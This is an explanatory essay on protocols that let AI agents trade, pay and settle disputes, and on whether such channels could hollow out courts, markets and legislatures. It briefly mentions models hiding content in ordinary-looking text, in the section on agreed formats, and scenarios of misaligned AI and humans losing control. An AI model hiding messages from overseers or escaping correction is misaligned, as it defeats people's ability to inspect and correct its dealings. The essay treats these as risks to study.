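# AI agents' own channels for trade, payment and disputes, and whether they could bypass human institutions

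## What agent channels are, and what makes an institution legible to people

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps and can take actions such as sending messages or making payments. Since late 2024, technology and payment companies have published standards that let agents find one another, exchange offers and pay. Developers and researchers have also proposed ways for agents to keep reputations, resolve disputes and agree on rules. People have long left most of this work to markets, courts and legislatures. If agents came to do much of it among themselves, those institutions might keep their officials and legal powers but decide less and less. How much that would matter depends on what people lose when they can no longer follow and challenge these dealings.

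### Agents and the channels between them

Most agents today run on a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual working cycle, in which the agent receives a goal in words, breaks it into subtasks, acts through a tool, reads the result and revises its plan. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. For example, a fruit importer might give an agent a budget to buy regular data on the weather in growing regions and on queues at ports. The importer is that agent's principal. If the company selling the data also uses an agent, the company is the second agent's principal.

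An agent channel is any protocol, market, ledger or message board through which agents deal with one another directly. Agents from different makers first need a protocol, which is a published set of message formats and steps that lets independently built systems work together. Such protocols predate language models. Sander and colleagues recount that in the early 1990s researchers developed KQML, a language in which programs exchanged messages of fixed types such as "ask" and "tell". A successor gave every message formal fields for sender, receiver and content. The newer protocols leave more room for ordinary language. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented a standard for connecting AI models to files, databases and business software. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presented Google's standard for connecting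 agents to one another, even when they share no memory or tools. A2A is an agent channel, while the Model Context Protocol mostly supplies what an agent needs before it deals with another.

Many of these channels borrow from cryptocurrency. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions copied across many computers, so that no single company can quietly change an entry. A wallet is software that holds the secret keys used to sign transactions on that ledger, and whoever controls the keys can spend the money. A stablecoin is a digital token on a blockchain whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves tokens when coded conditions are met, and it is not necessarily a legal contract.

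Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) describes an event in Abu Dhabi that combined several of these pieces. The organiser, a blockchain company, gave each participant's agent a wallet of stablecoins. The agents bought coffee and merchandise and paid one another for services. More than 200 people took part, and their agents spent a little over $1,000 in total that day. The organiser also covered the transaction fees, so the event is evidence that the pieces can work together, but it doesn't show much need for them yet.

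### The work of markets, courts and legislatures

A market matches buyers with sellers and sets prices. A court decides disputes over what happened or what one party owes another. A legislature makes rules that bind people who did not agree to them, which no contract can do.

A market, a court and a legislature all have a part in the importer's purchase when people handle it. The importer publishes a tender, a notice that sets out what data it wants and the deadline for bids. Five suppliers bid. Two buyers and a manager read the bids, score them for price and quality, and write a memo explaining their choice. The importer signs a contract with the winner and pays an invoice each month by bank transfer. In March the port data are out of date for nine days. The importer's staff call the supplier's account manager and ask for a credit, and if he refuses, the importer can sue. The tender makes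 suppliers compete as they would in a market, the request for a credit is backed by what a court could order, and a legislature has already written the contract and data-protection law that applies to both companies whether or not they agree to it.

### Legibility

The political scientist James C. Scott brought the word "legibility" into wide use with his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He meant legibility to the state, or how far officials can know what goes on among the people they govern. His later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) explains the idea with a road between two towns in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for neighbours, but several nearby towns have their own Durham Road, and an ambulance dispatcher needs a name that strangers can use. State maps therefore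 call it Route 77. Permanent surnames, land registers and uniform measures similarly made people, property and goods legible to officials. Without these aids, officials had to depend on local guides, who might well mislead them.

Scott thought that gathering this knowledge did harm. France once taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which harmed rural health for over a century. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species that they could count and sell. Yields held up for nearly a century before the soil and the trees declined. Scott added that large companies simplify the world in the same way, except that their simplifications have to be profitable. If agents had to report their dealings on a standard form, they or their principals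 might rearrange the dealings to suit the form, much as the peasants changed their houses to suit the tax.

Illegibility also harms people. In a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong described the late Roman countryside, which the emperor Justinian could barely see into. The landlord Flavius Apion, who also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, kept armed men who beat tenants who displeased him. The emperor's limited view left the tenants exposed to Apion. Likewise, a marketplace for agents that no regulator can inspect is still under the authority of whoever runs it.

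Scott uses "legibility" to describe how well officials can see and understand a society. To assess agent channels, we also need to consider how legible an institution is to the people its decisions affect. An institution is legible in this wider sense when people can see what was done, understand it, and contest it before someone with the power to change the result. These three conditions are not Scott's, but separating them is useful because an institution can meet some without meeting the others.

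Anyone can read the payments on a public blockchain, but it takes investigation to work out who paid, for what, and whether an AI agent was involved. The payment protocol x402, launched for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase by Reppel, Dalal and Kim (2025) in *Introducing x402*, attaches a stablecoin payment to an ordinary web request and records the transfer on such a blockchain. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, found about 198.9 million of these transfers on three blockchains, worth roughly $52.7 million. Bitquery (2026), in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month*, reported $2.6 billion on five blockchains in August 2026 alone. The two analytics firms measured different sets of payments, so their totals need not conflict, and both concluded that agents made only a small share of the payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, warn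 against using the number of transfers to measure adoption, because an interested party can manufacture them.

By contrast, the parties to a sealed arbitration choose a private judge, hear the evidence and receive reasons, so they understand the outcome well, but nobody else learns that there was a dispute. A person may also see and understand a decision but be unable to contest it, as when a website closes her account under a clearly published rule and offers no appeal.

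Speed makes agents' decisions harder to contest. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them as they happen. People will then mostly have to contest decisions afterwards, from records that somebody must have kept and be willing to hand over. An outsider who needs a marketplace's operator to explain its logs depends on that operator, as Scott's official depended on his local guide.

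### The same purchase through two agents

Suppose the importer now hands the purchase to its agent. The data company's agent has published an Agent Card, A2A's machine-readable description of what an agent can do. The importer's agent reads a few hundred cards in a marketplace's directory and contacts one supplier. Within seconds, the two agree on two cents per request, data no more than an hour old, and a refund for anything older. From then on, the importer's agent sends about 500 requests a day and uses x402 to pay for each one as it goes.

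When the port data go stale for nine days, the importer's agent files a complaint with a third agent, run by the marketplace operator. That agent compares the time stamps on the data with the agreed terms and finds for the importer. A smart contract then refunds the importer $90 from a deposit that the supplier had to make when it joined. The importer's staff learn of the dispute only if they read one line in a monthly summary.

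The purchasing half of this story resembles a real demonstration. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes how a marketing agency asked an agent to prepare a campaign for a protein bar. The agent bought social media research from one provider and eight images from another, making nine payments over x402 within a budget the agency had approved. Mastercard's service is still a pilot.

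The table shows what someone outside the importer's purchase, such as a rival supplier, a regulator or a journalist, could see, understand and contest at each step.

| Step | See | Understand | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender: finding a supplier | Yes, the notice is public | Yes, the importer wrote it for strangers | Somewhat: bidders can query the requirements |
| Tender: agreeing terms | The result, but not the rival bids | Yes, if the buyers share their memo | By complaint to the importer; in court on narrow grounds |
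| Tender: paying | Only the bank, auditors and tax officials | Yes for them, since the invoice names the service | Auditors and tax officials can demand an explanation |
| Tender: complaint | Only if it reaches a court | Yes, a judge gives reasons | The parties can appeal; others can press for a change in the law |
| Agents: finding a supplier | The cards, if the directory is open, but not the search | The cards, yes; the agent's choice, hardly | Only if the directory's operator hears complaints |
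| Agents: agreeing terms | No, the messages sit in private logs | Perhaps, if someone releases the logs | Rivals do not know that they lost |
| Agents: paying | Yes, each transfer is on a public ledger | Amounts and addresses, but not the purpose | The ledger offers no hearing |
| Agents: complaint | The refund, as one more transfer | The code, for a programmer; not the finding of fact | Only by an appeal in the terms, or if a party sues |

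The tender is only partly open, since the bids stay sealed and a private company has few obligations to losing bidders. Payments are easier to observe in the agents' case, because an outsider can watch their transfers but not the importer's bank account. The agents' channel is most clearly worse for agreeing terms. A supplier that loses a tender knows it has lost and can ask why, but a supplier whose card the agent passed over in a fraction of a second doesn't know there was a decision to ask about. It could work out that something was wrong only from a long run of missing sales, and even then it would need someone else's logs.

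### When a channel becomes a parallel institution

Software can take over much of an institution's work without creating a rival to it. When a stock exchange replaces its floor traders with a program that matches orders, the work is automated inside the institution, which keeps its rulebook, its regulator and its members' right to complain. A private contract doesn't create a rival either, however unusual its terms. Two companies may choose their own prices, deadlines and arbitrator, but a court can still refuse to enforce a term, set aside a deal that rests on fraud, or order the loser to pay.

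A parallel institution is a standing arrangement that performs the function of an existing institution outside it, without changing that institution's rules. It serves parties who have never met, applies its own rules to each new case and can punish those who break them. The importer's single purchase is not a parallel institution, but the marketplace might become one if thousands of buyers and sellers depended on it, its operator set the conditions for listing and decided every complaint, and exclusion from the directory would ruin a supplier. It would then be matching parties, judging disputes and, on a small scale, making law.

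The importer would keep its right to sue, but $90 hardly covers an hour of a lawyer's time, and a right that nobody finds worth using may have little effect on what happens. Displacement, or hollowing out, means that an institution loses its influence over outcomes while its legal form stays intact. Settling a dispute out of court isn't enough to show displacement, since the staff who rang the account manager did not go to court either. Most small disputes end without a judge, and the law can still shape how they end if both sides consider how a judge would rule. A marketplace would displace the courts if its decisions stayed the same no matter how the courts would rule.

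Such a marketplace would also be connected to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent economy as a set of linked digital markets in which agents transact with one another, and argue that it could never be completely sealed off from the human economy and still have value. They use "permeability" to mean how much events in each economy affect the other. The importer's agent buys data, for example, but the importer trades in physical fruit that people eat.

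### The infrastructure by date

Most of the groundwork is less than two years old. Beside x402, Hodge lists three other payment standards: Google's AP2, for checking that a user authorised a purchase; ACP, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, for buying within a conversation with an AI assistant; and MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, for payments between machines. The main dated steps are these:

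- 25 November 2024: Anthropic releases the Model Context Protocol, for connecting AI models to data and tools.
- 9 April 2025: Google announces A2A, for connecting agents to one another, with more than 50 partner companies.
- 6 May 2025: Coinbase launches x402, for paying within a web request.
- 23 June 2025: Google hands A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, as Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc (2025), in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, report.
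- 2 April 2026: the Linux Foundation (2026) announces an x402 Foundation to look after the protocol.
- June 2026: Mastercard announces Agent Pay for Machines, which covers cards, bank accounts and stablecoins.
- 14 July 2026: the x402 Foundation begins work with 40 members, among them Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

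## The argument that institutions could keep their form and lose their function

An institution can lose its influence without anyone changing its rules. In Britain every bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused since 1708. Ministers and members of Parliament came to make the decisions, and assent became a formality. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asks how kings who began with absolute power ended up as figureheads.

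Some researchers fear that courts, markets and legislatures could go the same way as people hand more of their affairs to AI. Applied to agent channels, the argument has five premises:

1. Agents can do among themselves the work for which people use institutions.
2. Where this is cheaper or faster, principals let their dealings move.
3. The dealings that move become less legible.
4. The old institution keeps its rules but decides fewer outcomes.
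5. People cannot easily bring the dealings back.

If all five premises hold, people lose influence in a way that is hard to see and hard to undo. But any premise could fail on its own. Agents might take over buying data but not buying houses, and if premise 5 is false, people can end the arrangement that the other four describe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, likewise focuses on people permanently losing the means to revise how AI operates, which takes more than AI doing a task that people once did.

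### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. People also influence these systems without trying to, because the systems need human work and thought to run. The US economy depends on people as both buyers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than elections do. They point to rentier states, whose governments live on oil revenue or similar income instead of citizens' taxes and so have less need to listen to citizens.

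Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and that this can happen without any AI system seeking power. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law is. At the extreme, people would permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, which the researchers count as an existential catastrophe.

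The argument about agent channels is narrower. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe AI replacing people inside institutions, whereas here the judges and officials keep their posts while their work moves to agent channels. Some of the reasoning still applies. A tribunal needs parties willing to use it and a public that thinks it is worth funding. An agent marketplace needs an operator, computers and paying customers, but it doesn't need the goodwill of outsiders affected by its decisions. Its customers are still people and companies, though, so some people would keep their leverage while others lost it.

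A critic of the wider thesis makes much the same point in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum. The critic argues that even if nobody earned wages, some people would still live on income from capital, and the leaders of states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control. The critic therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated in a few hands, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The critic guesses that a world in which everyone loses power although AI is well aligned is about ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is only one person's guess, but it is a reason to ask who owns the directory of any agent channel, who writes its terms and who can exclude a trader.

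### A tribunal with protected rules

In a hypothetical example, a tribunal hears 1,000 disputes a year between small businesses and their suppliers. A statute forbids the government to close it, fixes the number of judges, and guarantees every claimant a public hearing, written reasons and an appeal. Businesses then start buying through agents, in marketplaces that resolve complaints within minutes. Some years later, the agents resolve 950 of the 1,000 disputes through these marketplaces, and the tribunal hears the other 50.

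Nobody has broken the statute, which protects the tribunal and sets out what must happen once someone files a case, but doesn't require anyone to file one. The 50 remaining claimants get everything they are legally entitled to, and perhaps a better hearing than before, because the judges have more time. A rule that protects only an institution's existence or procedures can't prevent this kind of loss. To prevent it, a legislature would need rules about the other 950 disputes, such as a ban on traders signing away their right to a hearing.

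The tribunal also learns less from the cases it has left. Suppose the buyer was right in 600 of the original 1,000 disputes. The marketplaces take the routine complaints, in which a time stamp or delivery record shows who is right. The tribunal gets disputes with poor records and weak claims that a marketplace has already rejected, and the buyer is right in only 10 of these 50. A reader of the tribunal's annual report would conclude that 80% of complaints against suppliers have no merit, although buyers were right in 590 (62%) of the 950 disputes that went elsewhere.

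The report is misleading mainly because the disputes that reach the tribunal aren't a random sample, rather than because there are so few of them. A random sample of 50 disputes would give a rough but usable estimate of how often the buyer is right. With a true figure of 60%, the share in the sample would fall between about 46% and 74% about 95% of the time.

The damage to precedent may last longer. A precedent is a ruling that later judges follow in similar cases, and judges can make one only on a point that somebody brings before them. If none of the 50 cases concerns stale data, the tribunal never rules on how old data may be before a buyer deserves a refund, and the marketplace's refund formula becomes the working rule. Lawmakers who watch the tribunal for signs that a statute needs amending see none. Whole kinds of dispute disappear from the record. Precedent never rested on a fair sample,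 because most disputes end before a judge decides them, but earlier some disputes of these kinds still reached the record.

### What it costs to make a deal

Whether disputes would move in such numbers depends largely on cost. The usual way to think about this comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist if markets work so well. A fruit importer employs a driver instead of hiring one each morning at that day's price, because finding a driver, haggling over the fare and checking the work every day would take too much time and money. Economists use the term transaction costs for what people spend on making and keeping a deal, on top of the price of the thing itself. Courts lower some of these costs, since a trader who can sue has less need to investigate every stranger.

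Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, observe that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply. They expect change in three stages. At first, people give agents single tasks within existing routines. Agents then take over the routine steps, while people concentrate on judgment and oversight. Finally, companies redesign the routines around agents, which deal with one another through interfaces built for them. The five premises are mainly about this last stage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests why principals might go that far. Arrangements that run entirely on agents may be faster and more efficient than those that keep a person involved, and each handover can look reasonable on its own.

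Shahidi and colleagues point out that lower costs also lead to dealings that nobody would have bothered with before. A business will write off a $90 loss if claiming it back costs $400 in fees and staff time, but an agent that can bring the claim for a dollar will do so every time. A marketplace might therefore resolve thousands of complaints that no tribunal would ever have heard, so its large caseload would be poor evidence that the tribunal had lost any work.

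One objection to premise 1 is that agents still need human assets and legal title. Somebody has to own the warehouse, the servers and the bank account, and land sales have to be recorded in an official register. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* relies on ownership in a similar way when it predicts that people will keep their economic power. In reply, thezvi's *Dos Capital* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who scoffs at the idea that a superintelligent AI would respect property rights assigned by human law. Yudkowsky's point concerns AI far more capable than people, and the tribunal case doesn't depend on it, because a $90 refund for stale data doesn't involve a land registry. Agents could handle most small digital dealings between businesses while every building was still sold in the old way, so premise 1 is much more plausible for data than for land.

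A supporter of agent channels can accept premise 2 and welcome it. Courts are slow and expensive, and a business that gets its $90 back in a minute has done better than one with a right it can't afford to use. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, hopes for agents that faithfully represent people and find, bargain with and check on others for them at low cost. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, likewise aims to give a positive vision of society with very capable AI. The title recalls Coase's later argument, from 1960, that people could deal with many harms by bargaining among themselves if bargaining cost nothing and the law made clear who held which rights.

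For the two parties to a small dispute, this seems largely right. But Coase's argument depends on clear rights, and new kinds of dispute raise new questions about who holds which right, which a court or a legislature still has to answer. When the parties bargain instead of going to court, other people also lose a ruling that might have guided them in their own disputes. Making deals easier does not always make a market work better, either. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which are now so easy to send that employers receive several times as many as before and struggle to pick the right person. They conclude that adopting agents can make sense for each person and still leave everyone worse off.

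### Whether dealings become less legible

On premise 3, Shahidi and colleagues claim only that consumers can inspect less of what happens when their shopping agents deal with interfaces built for agents. But human dealings are often opaque too, as the importer's tender showed, and a phone call in which an account manager refuses a credit may leave no record. When agents negotiate in text, their operators can at least store the exchange.

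The effect therefore depends on what the agents replace. Outsiders can no longer see a complaint that moves from a public tribunal to a private log, but a negotiation that moves from the telephone to a stored exchange becomes easier to check if the operator keeps the exchange and lets somebody read it. The number of records is a further obstacle, since an importer whose agent makes 500 requests a day has more than 180,000 to look through after a year. Kulveit and colleagues, writing about government, warn that people may need more AI to review AI systems' decisions.

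Premise 3 is therefore weak as a general rule. It holds if nobody plans for inspection, but the people who design or regulate a channel can often make it false.

### Fewer cases, with and without displacement

The best objection to premise 4 is that a court also influences disputes it never hears, which lawyers call bargaining in the shadow of the law. A fall from 1,000 cases to 50 would then be weak evidence by itself that the court had lost its function.

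If the tribunal announced that it would now award buyers twice as much for stale data, the effect on disputes it doesn't hear would show whether it still has that influence.

| Situation | Disputes a year | Tribunal hears | Marketplaces resolve | After the tribunal doubles its awards | Displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes become rarer | 50 | 50 | 0 | Buyers in all 50 can expect double | No |
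| Parties leave for marketplaces that follow the tribunal | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | Marketplace refunds double too | Little |
| Parties leave for marketplaces that ignore it | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | Marketplace refunds stay the same | Yes |

In the first row, agents might check the data before paying for it, so fewer buyers would have cause to complain. The tribunal would hear fewer cases and its precedents would grow more slowly, but it would still govern the disputes that arise, so it would be odd to call this displacement.

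Such a case is easy to mistake for a worse one, in which the number of disputes falls while the number of wrongs stays the same. That could happen if an agent dropped small complaints because its principal told it to keep suppliers friendly, or if it failed to notice that it had received stale data. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to examine a sample of purchases and count how many went wrong, whether or not anyone complained.

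The second and third rows look identical in the tribunal's own statistics. In the second, marketplaces copy the tribunal's awards because a dissatisfied buyer could still sue and win, so the law still determines refunds even though the parties no longer use the tribunal. In the third, buyers can't afford to sue or fear exclusion from the marketplace if they do, so the operator can ignore the new award. Real marketplaces would probably fall somewhere between the two. If refunds rose by a quarter when the tribunal's awards doubled, for example, the tribunal would be partly displaced.

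Existing proposals for measuring human influence do not quite capture this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. Both figures could be high while the tribunal kept its influence, as in the second row. A researcher would learn more by watching what marketplaces do after the law changes.

### Bringing dealings back

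Any principal can switch off its own agent, which seems to count against premise 5, but an importer that does so may find that its suppliers now publish prices only for agents and no longer employ anyone to answer the telephone. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind competitors that don't. An agent that belongs to a marketplace is convenient, but a user can't easily take it elsewhere, and it may steer purchases in the platform's interest. Shahidi and colleagues call these "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. Some platforms might eventually deal with customers only through such an agent.

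Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. They distinguish agent economies that people design for a purpose from those that emerge as many people adopt agents. Unless something changes, they expect a vast one to emerge by accident, with a highly permeable boundary between it and the human economy. If that boundary were fully permeable and nobody had designed the agent economy, agents would in effect be taking part in the human economy as it is. People's choices together determine how permeable the boundary is, but no single person or company controls it. An importer can leave the existing system on its own, but it needs others to act with it to change that system.

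Permeability between the agent and human economies runs in both directions. Losses among agents can spread outwards. Tomašev and colleagues recall the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden and severe fall in share prices, and warn that a similar crash among agents could harm the human economy. Legal authority has to travel the other way, so that a court's ruling or a new statute changes what the agents do. Displacement is worst when losses spread easily to the human economy but the law has little effect on the agents. Tomašev and colleagues favour deliberate barriers, such as separate currencies for agents, to stop a crisis from spreading. Such a barrier could protect people's savings, but it would increase displacement if it also stopped court rulings from reaching the agents.

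People also regained some control after the flash crash. Within weeks, US regulators approved rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. They could act fast because they already supervised the exchanges, whereas an agent marketplace may have no supervisor.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual decline leave out this sort of resistance. He finds that in both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each change reinforces the next and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, and he thinks fear of advanced AI may disrupt society before the technology does. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that slow change gives people time to understand a problem and respond,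 perhaps with the help of AI.

Kulveit and colleagues address why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, arguing that companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that people who delegate more and more also lose the ability to challenge what they have delegated. These arguments explain how resistance could fail without showing that it will. Jedlička doesn't offer a forecast either, since he uses history mainly to illustrate possibilities. One of the mechanisms he lists is lock-in, which would make a change harder to reverse.

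In the tribunal case, if a legislature wanted the 950 disputes back, the judges would have to take on twenty times their current work. The protected rules would help, because the statute has kept the courtroom open and the judges in their posts. But the statute can't have kept up the judges' skills, and some of them may never have decided a case about stale data.

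## How agents find each other and decide whom to trust

To trade or resolve disputes among themselves, agents first have to find one another, exchange messages both sides can understand, and judge whether a stranger will do what it promises. Premise 1 holds only if they can do this without the company registers, banks and courts that people use. Protocols now handle finding and messaging fairly well. Judging strangers is harder, and a large public system built for this has so far filled up with empty entries and reviews that cost a few cents or less to fake.

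### Reaching tools and reaching other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as databases. A company connects its database to an MCP server, a program that lists what the database offers and how to ask for it. An agent reads the list when it connects and then requests what it needs. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, write that this replaces custom code for each pairing of model and system. Linking ten kinds of agent to twenty databases could require 200 custom connections, but with a shared standard developers adapt only 30 programs.

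By February 2026, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, and the software for building with MCP had 97 million downloads a month, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*. Automated systems download such software repeatedly, so the number of users is probably far smaller.

Agent2Agent (A2A) sets out how one agent hands work to another, and a single job may need both A2A and MCP. The fruit importer's agent might use A2A to ask a supplier's agent for port data, and the supplier's agent might then use MCP to look it up.

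The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now oversees both protocols. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block launched it in December 2025, and Anthropic donated MCP to it, according to news coverage listed by the foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that A2A joined the foundation in August 2026.

It is hard to tell how many companies use A2A. The Linux Foundation reports that more than 150 organisations support it (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026), but an organisation can support a standard without using it much. Rijo reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it (*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, 2026).

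### One request through A2A

Suppose the importer's agent wants a one-off report on queues at Mediterranean ports. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide to the stable version that the project fixed on 12 March 2026, describes three objects that A2A uses besides the Agent Card. A Message carries text, files or structured data. A Task is a piece of work with its own identification number and status, and an Artifact is what the work produces. The request goes through these steps:

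1. The importer's agent fetches the supplier's Agent Card from a fixed location on the supplier's website.
2. It picks the first connection method on the card that its own software supports, logs in as the card requires, and sends a Message asking for the report.
3. The supplier's agent may answer at once with another Message. For longer work it opens a Task, whose status changes from "submitted" to "working".
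4. If the supplier's agent needs to know which ports matter, it changes the status to "input required", and the importer's agent replies within the same Task.
5. The supplier's agent delivers the report as an Artifact and marks the Task completed. A Task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected.

Once a Task has ended, any further message to it produces an error. A Task has no status for a result that the customer disputes. If the report is wrong, the importer's agent has to complain by opening a new Task, which the supplier's agent can reject.

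A2A keeps much of this exchange private by design. An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents as "potentially opaque" and aims to let them cooperate without access to each other's internal state, a principle that version 1.0 keeps. A customer's agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A supplier has good reason to want this, since it wouldn't let a human customer read its internal files either. But the importer's agent also can't see whether the supplier checked three sources or copied an old report.

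The table shows what each party can see of the request. A host here is a company, such as a cloud provider, whose computers run one of the agents.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Importer's agent | The card, the messages, each change of status and the report | How the supplier's agent produced the report |
| Supplier's agent | The login, the request and later messages | The importer's budget and the other suppliers it considered, unless told |
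| Host | Potentially whatever its customer's agent stores or processes there, depending on the contract and the encryption | The other agent's internal work, unless it hosts both |
| Outsider | The supplier's card, if public; on the network, perhaps that two computers connected | The request, the report and whether anyone complained |

Only the two parties to an A2A exchange can observe it, although the Agentic AI Foundation calls such exchanges "observable", and even the parties may have no lasting record. The sample programs in Ghumare's guide keep Tasks only in the computer's working memory, so the record disappears when the program stops. A business would probably choose permanent storage, but whoever runs the agent makes that choice.

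The importer's agent can fetch a card from a website it already knows, but it needs a directory or some other list to discover an unfamiliar supplier. Sander and colleagues compared nine agent protocols and found that few offered a decentralised way to do this, so it is hard to avoid giving power to whoever runs the directory.

The supplier also writes its own card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* page, which describes a shortened version of the card, lists the required fields as a name, a description, connection methods, a version number and a list of skills. None of these fields records how the agent has behaved. Ghumare compares the sample requests on a card to advertising copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. Version 1.0 supports signed cards. A signature shows that a card came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has altered it since,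 but the holder may still have lied about what the agent can do.

### How far people can follow the messages

The same request can be easy or nearly impossible for a person to read, depending on how the agents write it.

| Form | The importer's request | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | Please send the current queue at Marseille, no more than an hour old. I can pay up to two cents. | The language |
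| Structured data | port: Marseille; maximum age: 3600 seconds; maximum price: 0.02 dollars | The definitions of the fields |
| A format agreed between the agents | MRS 3600 2 | The agents' agreement on what each item means |

Ordinary language is the easiest to read but can be ambiguous, for instance if an agent asks for "recent" data. Structured data is more precise, and a program can check thousands of messages for a missing price or an impossible date. Dave and colleagues propose a version of A2A for licensing nuclear reactors in which every message belongs to an agreed type, so an auditor could tell from its fields what action it calls for. The applicant and the regulator would put signed disclosures into a shared record that nobody could erase, and people would still decide the main safety questions. Such a channel might be easier to follow than the letters and meetings it replaced.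 Ordinary A2A doesn't require typed messages, so an agent can put everything in a Message as free text.

Agents agree on formats between themselves mainly to save money. If the importer's agent makes 500 nearly identical requests a day, having a language model read each one is wasteful. Under Agora, a protocol developed by Samuele Marro and colleagues, agents can use ordinary language for unusual requests and agree on a format for frequent ones. They describe the format in a plain-text document so that simple programs can handle the routine messages. Sander and colleagues report Marro's argument that no protocol can be fully versatile, efficient and portable (easy for any agent to adopt) at the same time, and Agora is a way to manage that trade-off.

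People can still read messages in an agreed format if somebody keeps the document that explains it. Without the document, an investigator who finds "MRS 3600 2" in a log can't tell whether the 2 stands for cents, ships or hours. A rule that only required operators to keep messages would therefore be too weak, because they could throw the document away. Models may also hide content in text that looks ordinary, so a person who can read a message may still miss something another agent would find in it.

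### Identity, reputation and accountability

An agent that can reach a supplier and understand its messages still has to decide whether to pay it. The agent can consider the supplier's identity, reputation and accountability, which people often call "trust" without distinguishing them.

- **Identity** tells an agent that it is dealing with the same party as before, or with a party that somebody vouches for.
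- **Reputation** is a record of how that party has behaved.
- **Accountability** means that somebody bears a cost if the party breaks its word, for example by paying a refund, losing a deposit or obeying a court order.

A signed Agent Card identifies a supplier, but the supplier may have no history. Even one with hundreds of good reviews may disappear with a customer's money and leave nobody to pursue. Reputation also depends on identity, because bad reviews do little harm to a cheat who can come back under a new name for free. Accountability can partly make up for a missing reputation. For example, people buy from unfamiliar shops because they expect a refund if the goods don't arrive.

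### ERC-8004's three registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain, so that strangers can assess each other without a company in the middle. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. Its designers meant it to fill a gap between A2A, which carries the messages, and x402, which carries the payments. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, explain its three registries:

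- The **Identity Registry** gives each agent a numbered token that links to a file describing the agent and its services. Anyone can register an agent by paying the blockchain's fee.
- The **Reputation Registry** stores reviews. Each review has a numerical score and up to two labels for what it measures, such as "uptime". An agent's registered owner and operators can't review it, but anyone else can. A reviewer can withdraw a review, though it stays on the ledger with a mark against it.
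- The **Validation Registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the work with its own money at stake, supply a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, or rely on secure hardware that certifies what it ran.

The owner of an identity token can sell it. Reviews are attached to the agent's number, so a buyer would take over a reputation that somebody else earned. A business can also be sold and keep its name, but a company register may show who the new owner is.

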